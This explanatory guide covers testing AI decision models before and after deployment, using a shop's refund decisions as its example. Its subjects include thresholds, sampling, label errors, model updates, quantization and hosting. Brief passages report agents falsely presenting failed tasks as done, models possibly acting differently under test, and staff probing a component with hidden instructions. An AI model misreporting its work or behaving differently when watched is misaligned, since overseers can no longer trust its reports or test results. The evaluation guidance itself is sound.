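Jev's probabilities are well calibrated on many ordinary questions. In the Bonn evaluation, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points when it chose from a list. Duan and colleagues measured a gap of 5.3 points for Jev and 11.6 for GPT-6 Luna, which was more accurate but had to write its probabilities out as text.

A careful reader could answer most of these questions with near certainty. Duan and colleagues also made 100 questions where certainty was impossible. Each gave the counts of four labels and asked for the probability that a hidden item had each label. On average, the most common label had a true probability of 35.6%. Jev picked that label every time but gave it a probability of 89.4%. Qwen3.8-27B, which wrote out its estimates without reasoning first, was wrong by only 2.9 points on average.

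This matters when a refund request leaves out something important. Suppose a kettle could have failed for four reasons, and the most likely, a manufacturing fault, has a probability of 36%. If the model reports 89% for that fault and the threshold is 80%, the shop would pay the refund on a guess. Rescaling all the probabilities would not fix this, because a correction strong enough for these requests would make the model underconfident on clear ones.

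### Accuracy against the share of cases accepted

Coverage is the share of a model's answers that software still accepts when it defers uncertain cases. Suppose a model has decided ten refund requests and staff have checked every answer. The table lists the answers from most to least confident, and each row shows what would happen if the shop accepted that answer and all those above it.

| Confidence | Decision | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted requests |
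|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 100% |
| 0.98 | Right | 20% | 100% |
| 0.96 | Right | 30% | 100% |
| 0.94 | Right | 40% | 100% |
| 0.91 | Wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 0.88 | Right | 60% | 83% |
| 0.80 | Right | 70% | 86% |
| 0.72 | Wrong | 80% | 75% |
| 0.61 | Right | 90% | 78% |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 70% |

A higher threshold usually increases both accuracy and the work left for staff, but it can also lower accuracy. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers accuracy from 86% to 80%, because it removes two right answers and keeps the wrong answer that has a confidence of 0.91.

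The best threshold depends on the costs of errors and reviews. Suppose every error costs €20, a review costs €4 and staff always decide correctly. Accepting all ten answers then costs €60 for three errors, accepting the top seven costs €32 for one error and three reviews, and accepting the top four costs €24 for six reviews. If an error costs only €3, accepting all ten is cheapest, at €9.

To compare models, Zhuang and colleagues calculated the highest coverage at which no more than 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. In the ten-case example, that would be 40%. The average over the 13 groups of tasks was 79.6% for StartLux-27B Instant, 72.3% for Perplexity Decider, 35.2% for Kev 27B, 19.3% for Jev and 14.5% for Clef. At these rates, staff reviews would cost the shop about €11,100 a month with Perplexity Decider and €25,900 with Kev.

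The same confidence threshold can also let through different numbers of errors with different models. At a confidence of at least 0.90, Kev answered 34.1% of the cases and was right on 93.8% of those, while JEV-27B answered 47.4% and was right on 88.9% of those. A company that replaced Kev with JEV-27B and kept the threshold would accept about 530 errors per 10,000 such cases instead of 210, although the two models are equally accurate overall.

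### A separate threshold for each task

A threshold looks better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. In the ten-case example, a threshold of 0.94 gives perfect accuracy because it lies just above the confident error. But a model that got one in ten of its confident answers wrong would still get the top four all right 66% of the time. The shop should choose its threshold on one set of checked requests and measure accuracy and coverage on another. The coverage figures for Kev, Jev and the others are optimistic for the same reason, since the researchers used the correct answers to find the thresholds.

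Deußer and colleagues chose thresholds for four datasets, using up to 1,000 separate examples for each. This raised Jev's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75 for spotting unfair clauses in online terms of service. Its score for spotting attempts to make a chatbot break its rules rose from 0.72 to 0.83 with the best threshold, 0.85. Qwen's score on that task fell slightly with its own new threshold, so a threshold chosen on separate examples can still make results worse.

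A new threshold helps only if the model ranks cases well. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Jev missed half of the hidden instructions in the test of 116 messages, but its AUROC was 0.982. A lower threshold could probably catch many more with few false alarms, though the test is too small to give more than a rough estimate. For void clauses in German consumer contracts, the AUROC was 0.784, and no other threshold improved Jev's result.

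Even closely related questions can need very different amounts of review. In the crash-report study that Tang and Zheng describe, Jev coded many features of each accident. When the researchers treated all features together, people had to review only 0.8% of the records Jev had flagged to reach 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the flagged records were correct. For individual features, they had to review up to 72%. If the shop asks one question about faults and another about late returns, each question needs its own threshold.

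### When a model should decline to answer

The shop could also offer the model "escalate" as an option and act on whatever it picks, but this is no substitute for a threshold in the software. Du and colleagues tested something similar on questions of clinical judgment, either replacing the correct option with "none of the above" or keeping all the options and adding one for declining to answer. Most models did poorly at recognising that the correct answer was missing, and most also made poor use of the option to decline. Models with high accuracy and steady answers did not necessarily do well on these tests.

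How the question was asked also affected how well Jev's confidence identified correct answers. Normally Jev splits its probability among all the options. Du and colleagues instead asked a yes/no question about each option and divided each "yes" probability by the sum of them all. In their illustration, the "yes" probabilities for four possible diagnoses are 0.84, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, which add up to 0.90, so the leading diagnosis ends up with about 0.93.

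This method gave both versions of Jev higher accuracy on the accepted cases at every threshold and coverage level tested. It did not help all of the other models. The shop could try it with three yes/no questions, one each for approving, denying and escalating.

Setting a confidence threshold does not make a model useful for a task it cannot do. Jev came close to the best ordinary models on cases that depended mainly on text, but on measurements from patients it was right only 36–39% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemma 4 31B. On one set of measurements, Jev was right at most 27.6% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 53.5% of the time.

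### When the second model repeats the error

Staff are expensive, so many systems pass uncertain cases to a stronger model before passing them to a person. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, Jev judged the easy cases and GPT-6 judged the rest. The combination scored 92.5 at 57% of the cost of using GPT-6 alone, which scored 93.1.

A second model can correct only the cases it receives. Suppose the shop's first model decides 8,000 requests confidently, with 160 errors, and would get 400 of the other 2,000 wrong. If a stronger model handles those 2,000 and gets only 200 wrong, total errors fall from 560 to 360, but that total still includes the first model's 160 confident errors.

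Raising the threshold would send more of these errors to the second model, but it may correct few of them. Tang and Zheng describe a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which Jev and several other models marked answers against a set of criteria. On the errors where Jev was most confident, the other models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. At that rate, a second model would correct about 6 of the shop's 160 confident errors. Passing uncertain cases to other models improved the overall result by at most 1.5 points over the best single judge. The 96% comes from only 84 errors, and when every model disagrees with the human label, the label may be wrong.

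Passing a request to a second model can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. StartLux-27B AutoThink solved 86.9% of the sets overall in the benchmark by Zhuang and colleagues, compared with 75.4% for the Instant version. But on the policies where the possible decisions are approve, deny and escalate, it solved 86.1%, while the Instant version solved every set. The shop should therefore test the second model on the requests it would receive, and have staff check a random sample of the confident answers that are not passed to it.

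## What a test for one task must contain

The shop needs past requests with known correct answers to choose a model, set a threshold or decide what to send to staff. Collecting them is the slow and expensive part of a test, and later calculations cannot correct mistakes made during collection.

Software engineers use fault-finding tests to look for inputs that make a system fail, so they can fix it, and acceptance tests to estimate how often it will fail in ordinary use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that many published benchmarks are closer to fault-finding, because they collect difficult questions without regard to how often people ask them.

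The number of faults in a system can be a poor guide to how often it fails. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten over the same period.

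Zhao mainly argues that the same model can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. In an earlier study that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Users who sent nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get 87% of answers right, and users with the opposite mix would get 59%. Zhao proposes a research programme for measuring reliability this way, but nobody has yet validated the whole method on a real service.

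### Define the decision and the acceptable risk

The shop first has to define what counts as one decision. A customer may write three times about the same kettle, and the test should treat that as one request with one outcome. The shop also has to decide how to score an escalation. Sending a clear-cut request to staff wastes €4 but harms nobody, so the shop can record it as a cost instead of an error. It needs to count wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately, because a wrong approval costs €40 and a wrong refusal costs €10.

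In NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an international network of government testing bodies similarly advises evaluators to state their purpose before they pick a test, because the purpose affects every later choice. An employer screening job applications, for example, may worry more about missing good candidates or more about letting weak ones through.

Testers must also set the standard for passing before they see the results. Zhao gives an invented example of a service that answers billing questions. Its owner will accept it only if the upper 95% confidence limit on serious failures, roughly the highest rate that is still plausible given the results, is below 2.5% of conversations. If the estimate is 1.8% and the upper limit is 2.9%, the service does not pass, although its true failure rate may well be below 2.5%. With the same estimate from about 1,400 independent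 conversations, it would have passed.

### Sample the requests the shop really gets

An operational profile is the mix of cases a system will handle in use and how often each kind occurs. The simplest way to make the test cases match it is to draw requests at random from the past twelve months, which covers both the rush after Christmas and quiet weeks. Requests recalled by staff make a poor sample because people remember the unusual ones.

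A random sample contains few of the rare, expensive requests, so the shop should add more of them and then weight the results by how often each kind occurs. Suppose 5% of requests are for more than €200, but the shop tests 300 ordinary requests and 200 expensive ones. The component gets 6 of the ordinary requests wrong (2%) and 20 of the expensive ones (10%). The raw error rate is 26 out of 500, or 5.2%, but the weighted rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10%, or 2.4%. At 10,000 requests a month, the shop should expect 240 errors. The test also shows that the component is five times as likely to get an expensive request wrong as an ordinary one.

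A new shop has no past requests. It can invent some to look for faults, but it will learn little from them about how often the model will get real requests wrong. Tang and Zheng found that at least seven of the early studies of decision models used synthetic data in some part of their evaluation. In one of them, an AI agent wrote both the texts and the correct answers. A new shop would do better to let staff decide its first few hundred requests and keep those as its sample.

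### How many requests are enough

Suppose the component makes no errors on 300 random requests. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, which still allows 100 errors a month. After *n* cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

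The same sample measures wrong approvals less precisely, because only about 60 of the 300 requests would be invalid. Even if the model approved none of them, its true error rate on invalid requests could still be 5%. At that rate the shop would approve about 100 invalid requests a month and lose €4,000.

A good component can also fail a test because the sample is too small. Suppose the shop requires 95% confidence that wrong approvals make up less than 2% of all requests. A sample of 500 may contain at most four wrong approvals. A component with a true rate of 1% would produce five on average, so it would fail more often than not. In a sample of 1,500, the shop could allow 20 wrong approvals, and the same component would pass about 92% of the time.

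These calculations assume that the requests are independent. If 100 of the 1,500 concern one batch of leaking kettles, the component will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong, so the shop learns little more from them than it would from a handful.

### Check the answers before scoring the models

Busy staff make mistakes, so the record of what they decided at the time, though the obvious source of correct answers, will contain some wrong ones. A component that decided those cases correctly would lose a point for each.

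Published tests also contain faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined samples from 15 well-known benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and checked by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They found problems with up to 30% of the questions in the reading-comprehension benchmarks. One arithmetic question described 14 bags holding 28 cookies in total and asked how many bags of cookies there were, but the official answer was 2 instead of 14.

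Faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors on most of the benchmarks. Almost every model still made real errors on almost every cleaned benchmark. When asked which of two events happened second, three of the models named the first event more than 85% of the time. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. Faulty answer keys are a bigger problem with newer models, because fewer of the apparent errors are the model's own.

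If a component decides 98% of yes/no requests correctly and the answer key is wrong on an unrelated 3%, the component will score about 95%. About 60% of its apparent errors will be errors in the key.

The shop can use the same method to save labour. One employee labels every request. If any candidate model disagrees with a label, a second employee labels that request again without seeing the first label. This misses requests on which all the models make the same mistake as the first employee, so the second employee should also check a random tenth of the remaining requests. Vendrow and colleagues likewise describe their count of faulty questions as a minimum.

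Coarse labels need less correction than detailed ones. Reviewers for *ATBench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, checked every record twice and brought in a third person to settle disagreements. They changed only 5 labels for whether a record was safe, but 165 labels for the source of the risk, the kind of failure or the harm. The shop will probably find it easier to agree on "deny" than on the reason.

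Some requests, like the one about the boiled kettle, have no correct answer until the shop decides on one. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three people judged 40 refund, warranty and claim requests from the written policy alone, and the policy did not directly settle 35 of them. The researchers deliberately picked close calls, so the share among ordinary requests would be much lower. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes banking tasks that no correct agent could pass, because the official solution depended on something the policy left open or contradicted. For such requests, the shop can clarify its policy or make "escalate" the correct answer.

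Automatic scoring can also mark a correct answer wrong. *A Validity Audit of Tool-Calling Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which a customer cancelled two flights and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scoring program marked this wrong because the reply did not contain the number 1628. NAAIMES recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample before relying on the automatic scores.

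Refused requests are the hardest to label because the customer returns the kettle for inspection only after an approval. The label for a refusal therefore depends on the paperwork alone. Samani and Atkeson describe this as a general limit, since a system receives outcomes only for the answers it acts on or checks. The shop could ask for the kettle back in a small random share of refused cases, at the cost of postage.

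### Compare models on the same requests

Suppose one model is 94% accurate and another 92%, and on 10% of requests exactly one of them is right. The better model is then the only correct one on 6% of requests and the weaker model on 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs

*n* = (1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √(0.10 − 0.02²))² / 0.02²

requests, which comes to about 2,000. If it tested each model on a separate sample, it would need about 2,550 for each.

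To compare the two models, the shop needs to label only the 200 or so requests, out of 2,000, on which they disagree. This costs about €800 instead of €8,000, and it works because a request on which both models give the same answer cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. It shows which model is better but not how accurate either one is. The two-point difference amounts to 200 errors a month, which cost between €2,000 and €8,000.

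Picking the highest scorer from many candidates also introduces selection bias. Suppose the shop tries five models with four prompts each on 200 requests, and all 20 combinations have a true accuracy of 90%. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would score about 94%, four points above its true accuracy. With 2,000 requests the excess would be about 1.3 points. It also shrinks if the candidates make many of the same errors.

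Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected excess as (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *κ* is 1.87 for 20 candidates, and *h*² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If the 20 candidates differ in quality by as much as luck makes their scores differ, *h*² is 0.5, *σ* is 3 points, and the winner's score is still about 2.8 points too high on average.

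As with thresholds, the remedy is to test the chosen model on a second sample that nobody has used for any choice. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that this second sample gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen model, whereas the model's score on the sample used to select it is, on average, either right or too high.

Before anyone looks at the second sample, the shop has to freeze everything that affects a decision: the model version, the prompt, the names of the options, the reasoning setting, the confidence threshold and the code that reads the answer. If it rewords the prompt after a disappointing result and tests again on the same sample, it is using that sample to choose the prompt. Tang and Zheng found at least seven studies in which researchers made such choices after seeing results. In one, on video quality, redesigning the inputs several times raised the main correlation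 from 0.58 to 0.80.

### Repeat and reword each request

Running each request several times shows how often a customer would get a different answer by asking again, and whether the component succeeds on every attempt (pass^*k*). The extra runs add very little evidence about accuracy.

For *N* cases with *R* runs each, the variance of the average score is

(*B* + *W*/*R*) / *N*

where *B* is how much the success rate varies from case to case and *W* is how much the result varies between runs of the same case. More runs reduce only *W*/*R*, while more cases reduce both parts.

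In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts. On average, the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Doubling the number of problems would have narrowed it by 29%.

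When Zhou and colleagues treated the 495 runs as independent results, their intervals were about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking. A study that Tang and Zheng review also counts repeated runs separately. It reports that Jev gave 100 correct answers out of 100, but these were 20 scientific choices repeated five times. A perfect result on 20 cases allows an error rate of up to 14%, compared with less than 3% for 100 independent cases.

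*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar new questions. Uncertainty intervals are narrower for the first measure, and two models can differ clearly on it but not on the second. The shop needs the second measure because its customers will send new requests.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running each case two or three times and spending the rest of the budget on more cases. Their formula for the best number of runs gives about eleven if a label costs €4, a run costs one cent, and results vary as much as they did on the programming problems they measured. But for the same money, eleven runs would make the interval only about 2% narrower than three would, so the shop can stop at three.

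Different wordings need a similar check. Zhao cites an experiment in which reformatting the prompt without changing its meaning changed the accuracy of Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, by up to 76 percentage points. The shop controls its own prompt but not how customers write. Useful variations keep the correct answer the same and resemble real customer messages, such as one full of typos or one that mentions the leak only in the last line. Old emails and chat messages are a better source of these variations than a paraphrasing program.

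Five versions of one request count as one case in the calculations above. The shop should count how many decisions change between versions rather than rely on the average score. It should also rename and reorder the options once to see whether the component follows the options' definitions.

### Compare with a rule, with staff and with a cheaper model

To judge an accuracy of 97%, the shop needs to know how it would do without the model. The table shows invented monthly results for five ways of handling the 10,000 requests. The models send the requests they are least confident about to staff, and the error counts include the staff's mistakes.

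| Method | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | Staff decisions | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | €80,000 |
| Staff decide everything | 60 | 100 | 10,000 | €43,400 |
| Fixed rule, staff decide the rest | 60 | 80 | 6,000 | €27,200 |
| Small model, staff decide the rest | 120 | 200 | 2,000 | €14,800 |
| Large model, staff decide the rest | 90 | 150 | 1,500 | €11,200 |

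The fixed rule approves unopened items returned within 30 days, denies anything returned later and leaves everything else to staff. It saves half as much as the large model without using a model. A shop that compared the large model only with its staff would credit the model with the whole €32,200 saving.

The comparison should include staff because they also make mistakes. The shop can score their original decisions against the checked answers, just as it scores a model. The employees who check the answers must not be the ones who made the original decisions, because they would tend to confirm their own work.

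### Test the whole system

A model that does well alone may do worse inside a company's software. Many companies use software that finds similar past cases and shows them to the model alongside the policy. Yao and colleagues gave seven models close-call requests, each with three nearly identical past cases. When they changed the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" but left the facts the same, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong and that its decision should follow the written criteria reduced the increase to 22 points.

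Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not follow the recorded decisions in this way, but the facts of the past cases still influenced them. With the decisions removed, all six Claude and GPT models had approval rates 13 to 41 points lower when the past cases were strong than when they were weak. In one example, a guest asked for a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek dismissed this as a minor inconvenience when the past cases involved guests with no hot water or no running water at all.

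The effects would be smaller on ordinary requests, because Yao and colleagues chose requests that DeepSeek had decided both ways. When the past cases resembled a request other than the one being decided, the effect of their recorded decisions on DeepSeek fell to 6 points and was no longer statistically clear. Still, a shop that adds past cases after testing a model without them is running an untested system.

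The test should also check what the system did, not only what it told the customer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 1,730 of which failed. In 45% of the failures in the airline set and 47% in the retail set, the agent presented the job as done although the records were wrong, which the paper calls a "false success". In telephone support, the share was 3%. The refund test should therefore compare the payment record with the correct amount.

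Samani and Atkeson advise also recording the model's original answer, before any other part of the system changes it. If the model approves 50 late refunds and a date check in the code blocks them all, the final results look perfect, but the shop would want to know about those approvals before considering whether to remove the check.

### Run the component alongside staff

In a parallel run, the component receives every live request and records a decision, while staff decide as before without seeing the component's decision. The software pays refunds based only on the staff's decisions. A one-week run at the shop covers about 2,300 requests. The run exposes problems that don't show up in old records, such as missing delivery dates, unreadable attachments and slow replies at busy times.

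A second employee then reviews the requests where the component and staff disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes both made.

A parallel run also partly addresses the concern that a model may behave differently when it can tell a test from real use. The model receives the same text as it would if its decisions counted, because the software discards the answer only afterwards. The shop has to keep signs of a test out of that text, such as a customer called "Test User" or an order dated two years ago. A parallel run cannot rule out behaviour that some later situation might trigger, so limits in the code are still necessary.

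A parallel run doesn't show how customers would react to the component's decisions, because they see only the staff's. If a certain phrase reliably makes the component pay out, nobody will discover it until the component goes live. The shop could start by letting the component decide a tenth of the requests and watch whether approvals rise.

In the table's example, each week of parallel running postpones a saving of about €7,400. A second week is worth it only if the shop finds problems in the first week that it needs to fix.

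### Errors too rare for a test to find

Suppose the component mistakenly pays out €5,000 for a bulk order on one request in 10,000. Each such error costs as much as 125 ordinary wrong approvals, but a random sample of 300 requests has only a 3% chance of including one. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, the shop would have to label about 30,000 requests, at a cost of €120,000.

A limit in the code, such as the €100 cap on automatic refunds, prevents this error with far less work. But the code has to cover every way the loss can happen. A cap on single refunds does not stop 50 refunds of €100 to the same customer, so the shop also needs a monthly limit for each customer.

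In a fault-finding test, staff can spend a day trying to trick the component with forged receipts, hidden instructions or claims to be the manager. Each success reveals something they can fix, but the number of successes cannot be used to estimate how often customers will try the same thing. Zhao notes that a low failure rate on ordinary requests does not show that a system is secure against attackers either.

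Code cannot detect some rare errors, such as a refusal that leaves a customer with a dangerous heater. If even one such error would be intolerable, no affordable test can justify automating that decision, and staff should handle requests that mention injury or fire.

### What published tests of decision models leave out

Tang and Zheng turned the weaknesses they found in early studies of decision models into a 14-item checklist. They scored the 27 papers that evaluate a model on nine of the items and left out the other five, which they could not judge reliably from the papers' text. The totals vary because some items did not apply to some papers or were unclear.

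| Checklist item | Papers that met it |
|---|---|
| Compare with option probabilities from an ordinary model | 5 of 26 |
| Compare with a cheap text-writing model that also passes on uncertain cases | 1 of 5 |
| Compare with a model trained for the task | 7 of 13 |
| Show how far apart models score on the test | Not scored |
| Check individual decisions when requests are repeated, reordered or reworded | 17 of 26 |
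| Swap the option names or use neutral ones | 1 of 27 |
| State where the cases and correct answers came from | Not scored |
| State the exact model version and the date | Not scored |
| Give confidence intervals or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
| Disclose choices made after seeing test data | Not scored |
| Measure calibration | 13 of 17 |
| Report accuracy on the most confident answers, by task | Not scored |
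| Set thresholds on separate data or in advance | 7 of 7 |
| Report speed with and without stored answers to repeated requests | 3 of 20 |

The papers did well on thresholds and badly on comparisons with cheaper alternatives, which a buyer needs most. The papers were very early, so later work may be more careful. The checklist is meant for researchers comparing models, and it has no item for the cost of each kind of error or for whether the cases match a buyer's operational profile. A study could therefore meet all 14 items and still not give the shop an estimate for its own refunds.

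### When a light test is enough

The full procedure would cost the shop about €11,000. Labelling the 300 requests used to write the prompt and narrow down the candidates would cost €1,200, and comparing the two best candidates would cost €800. The final sample would cost about €8,000 for 1,500 random requests, 200 expensive ones and about 300 second opinions. Extra reviews during the parallel week would add €1,000. If the large model saves €32,200 a month compared with staff, the shop would recover the cost in about ten days.

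A shop with 200 requests a month would save about €640 a month and need 17 months to recover the same amount, and it would probably change models before then. It could test the component on 60 requests instead. If the component makes no errors on them, its error rate is probably below 5%, which means fewer than 10 errors a month. With a cap on refunds and regular spot checks, that may be good enough. Otherwise, staff can keep deciding all the requests for €800 a month.

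A light test is also reasonable when errors are cheap and easy to notice. If a misfiled message costs ten cents, raising accuracy from 95% to 97% on 10,000 messages a month saves €20 a month, which is less than the cost of ten labels. The company can read a hundred results, confirm that the software handles unreadable replies safely and deploy the component.

A task with few cases still needs a thorough test when errors are serious and hard to reverse. A public office that decides 50 emergency housing applications a month would have too few cases to establish a low error rate within a year, and a wrong refusal could leave a family on the street. The office should leave refusals to staff and use the component, if at all, to find applications that staff can approve quickly.

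## When a tested component must be tested again, and what the rules require

The shop's test covered one version of one model, run in one way, with one prompt, on the past year's requests. The result can become unreliable when any of these changes, and the shop will not always know when one has.

### Updates to a hosted model

A shop that rents a model selects it by name. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Others include a date and should always refer to the same version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats using an alias as a programming fault, because the software's behaviour can change while its code stays the same.

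Even a model with a dated name can change. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether and how much to invest in an invented start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. GPT-4.1 received the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026. It offered founders from elite universities €16,950 more than others in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared between the two tests. The overall pattern changed by more than chance would explain, though no single effect passed the strictest test. GPT-4.1 chose to invest every time in both years, so a buyer who used only its yes-or-no answer would have seen no change.

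Some of a model's behaviour can change while the rest stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes two tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven weeks apart, under a model name that Anthropic documents as fixed. The effect of option order roughly halved, while a bias linked to question wording did not change. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in the first test and before none in the second.

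Sometimes the provider replaces the model altogether. In September 2026, DeepSeek redirected requests for one model to a newer one without warning, according to *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026). The responses included the new model's name, so software that records this name with every decision would have detected the switch. Only a repeated test could reveal the changes in GPT-4.1 and Claude.

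Buyers cannot count on much notice before a model is retired. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but Facchini found that it gave three for GPT-4.1. None of the six companies whose public terms Facchini examined guarantees that a model will stay the same.

A model's successor needs the same full test as any new candidate. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by an average of 8 points from one generation to the next, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. Errors can also move to a different part of the decision. Among the start-ups that DeepSeek's models chose to fund, the gap in funding amounts between elite and other founders fell from €30,435 with the old model to €9,403 with its successor, which would have looked like an improvement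 if only the amounts had been tested. But the gap in how often the two groups received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points.

### Compression of an open-weight model

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits for each parameter. Anyone who downloads it can round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but slightly changes the model's calculations.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how compression affects two decision models from Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The larger one, Clef, takes up 54 gigabytes uncompressed and 17 to 20 gigabytes at 4 bits. The table compares four compressed versions of Clef with the original on 31,275 public questions.

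| Version of Clef | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, Q8_0 | 264 (0.8%) | 126 | 104 | −0.07 points |
| 8-bit, FP8 | 520 (1.7%) | 241 | 208 | −0.11 points |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | 1,000 (3.2%) | 436 | 430 | −0.02 points |
| 4-bit, NVFP4 | 1,502 (4.8%) | 762 | 560 | −0.65 points |

Some of these changes come from the software that runs the model, since switching that software without compressing the model changed about 155 answers. Even so, at the Q4_K_M version's rate, about 320 of the shop's customers a month would get a different decision, although the model would be almost exactly as accurate as before.

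Questions on which the original Clef had a confidence below 0.7 accounted for at least 97% of the changes at 8 bits and at least 79% at 4 bits. A shop that already sends such requests to staff would avoid most of these changes. Compression can also make better use of memory. The Q4_K_M version of Clef was about 1.5 points more accurate than the uncompressed 9-billion-parameter model and needs slightly less memory.

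*Chinese Decision* (2026) similarly reports that 8-bit versions of three small decision models agreed with the originals on about 99% of 307,900 decisions. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), a 4-bit version of a model that scores other models' answers made a different decision from the original in 3.99% of cases, while its accuracy moved by 0.03 points. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that compression usually reduced accuracy by between 1% and 4%, but losses on individual tasks can be larger. An 8-bit version of Phi-2, an older small model, lost 17% in accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive.

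As in any comparison of two models, staff need to judge only the requests on which the compressed version and the original differ. If the two differ on 3.2% of 2,000 past requests, staff need to judge 64, at a cost of about €256.

### Different hosts for the same open weights

Many companies host the same open-weight models, often at different prices. Moonshot AI, which developed one such model, Kimi K2, compared how well other hosts ran it. It sent each host the same 4,000 requests and examined the tool calls, which are structured instructions for software to do something, such as look up an order.

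The November 2025 results in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* vary widely by host. All of K2 0905's tool calls had a valid format on Moonshot's own service and five outside hosts, but only 72% did on Together, another host. A refund component with that fault would fail on more than a quarter of its tool calls, even though the shop had chosen a good model.

A valid format did not guarantee the same behaviour. Every tool call from the host Groq was valid, but Groq scored 70% for making tool calls on the same requests as Moonshot's service, and Nebius scored 51%. Moonshot's service averaged 84% when compared with itself, because the model's answers vary at random, so 84% is the fair baseline for the other hosts. Moonshot competes with these hosts, but it published its test program and half of the requests so that buyers can repeat the comparison.

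Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the poor results it investigated to wrong settings for how the software picks each token. Another cause was the chat template, the code that arranges a conversation into the text a model receives. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, tells users to get a corrected template for K2. Constrained decoding would fix the invalid formats, but it cannot make a model call a tool at the right time.

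These gaps probably come more from faulty set-ups than from hosting itself. When Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the same uncompressed decision models in different software, between 0.25% and 0.67% of 2,400 decisions changed. Before moving to a new host, the shop should send a few hundred past requests to both hosts with identical settings and compare the replies.

A host can also change its set-up later. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 combinations of model and host every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests that the host has changed something. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which also made up most of the sample. At GPT-4.1's prices, the check costs about 14 cents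 a year. It cannot show whether any refund decisions changed, and it works only with hosts that reveal probabilities.

Some faults affect only some requests. In August 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. Anthropic (2025) reported that this affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% on Amazon's service. After one request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. A buyer's nightly test could therefore pass while some customers kept getting worse answers.

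### An edited prompt

A prompt edit that fixes one problem can cause another. In Hakim's experiment, asking for short answers helped the large models on the selected questions but slightly hurt the small ones. Facchini cites a 2026 study by Tanlamai and colleagues in which telling a model to ignore discrimination-related content could even widen a racial gap.

The effect of a prompt can also reverse when the model changes. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* describes a short command used to stop a DeepSeek model from reasoning at length. In September 2026, a month after the first runs, the same command made the model's reasoning longer. The shop should therefore retest its prompt after a model update, even if nobody has edited the prompt.

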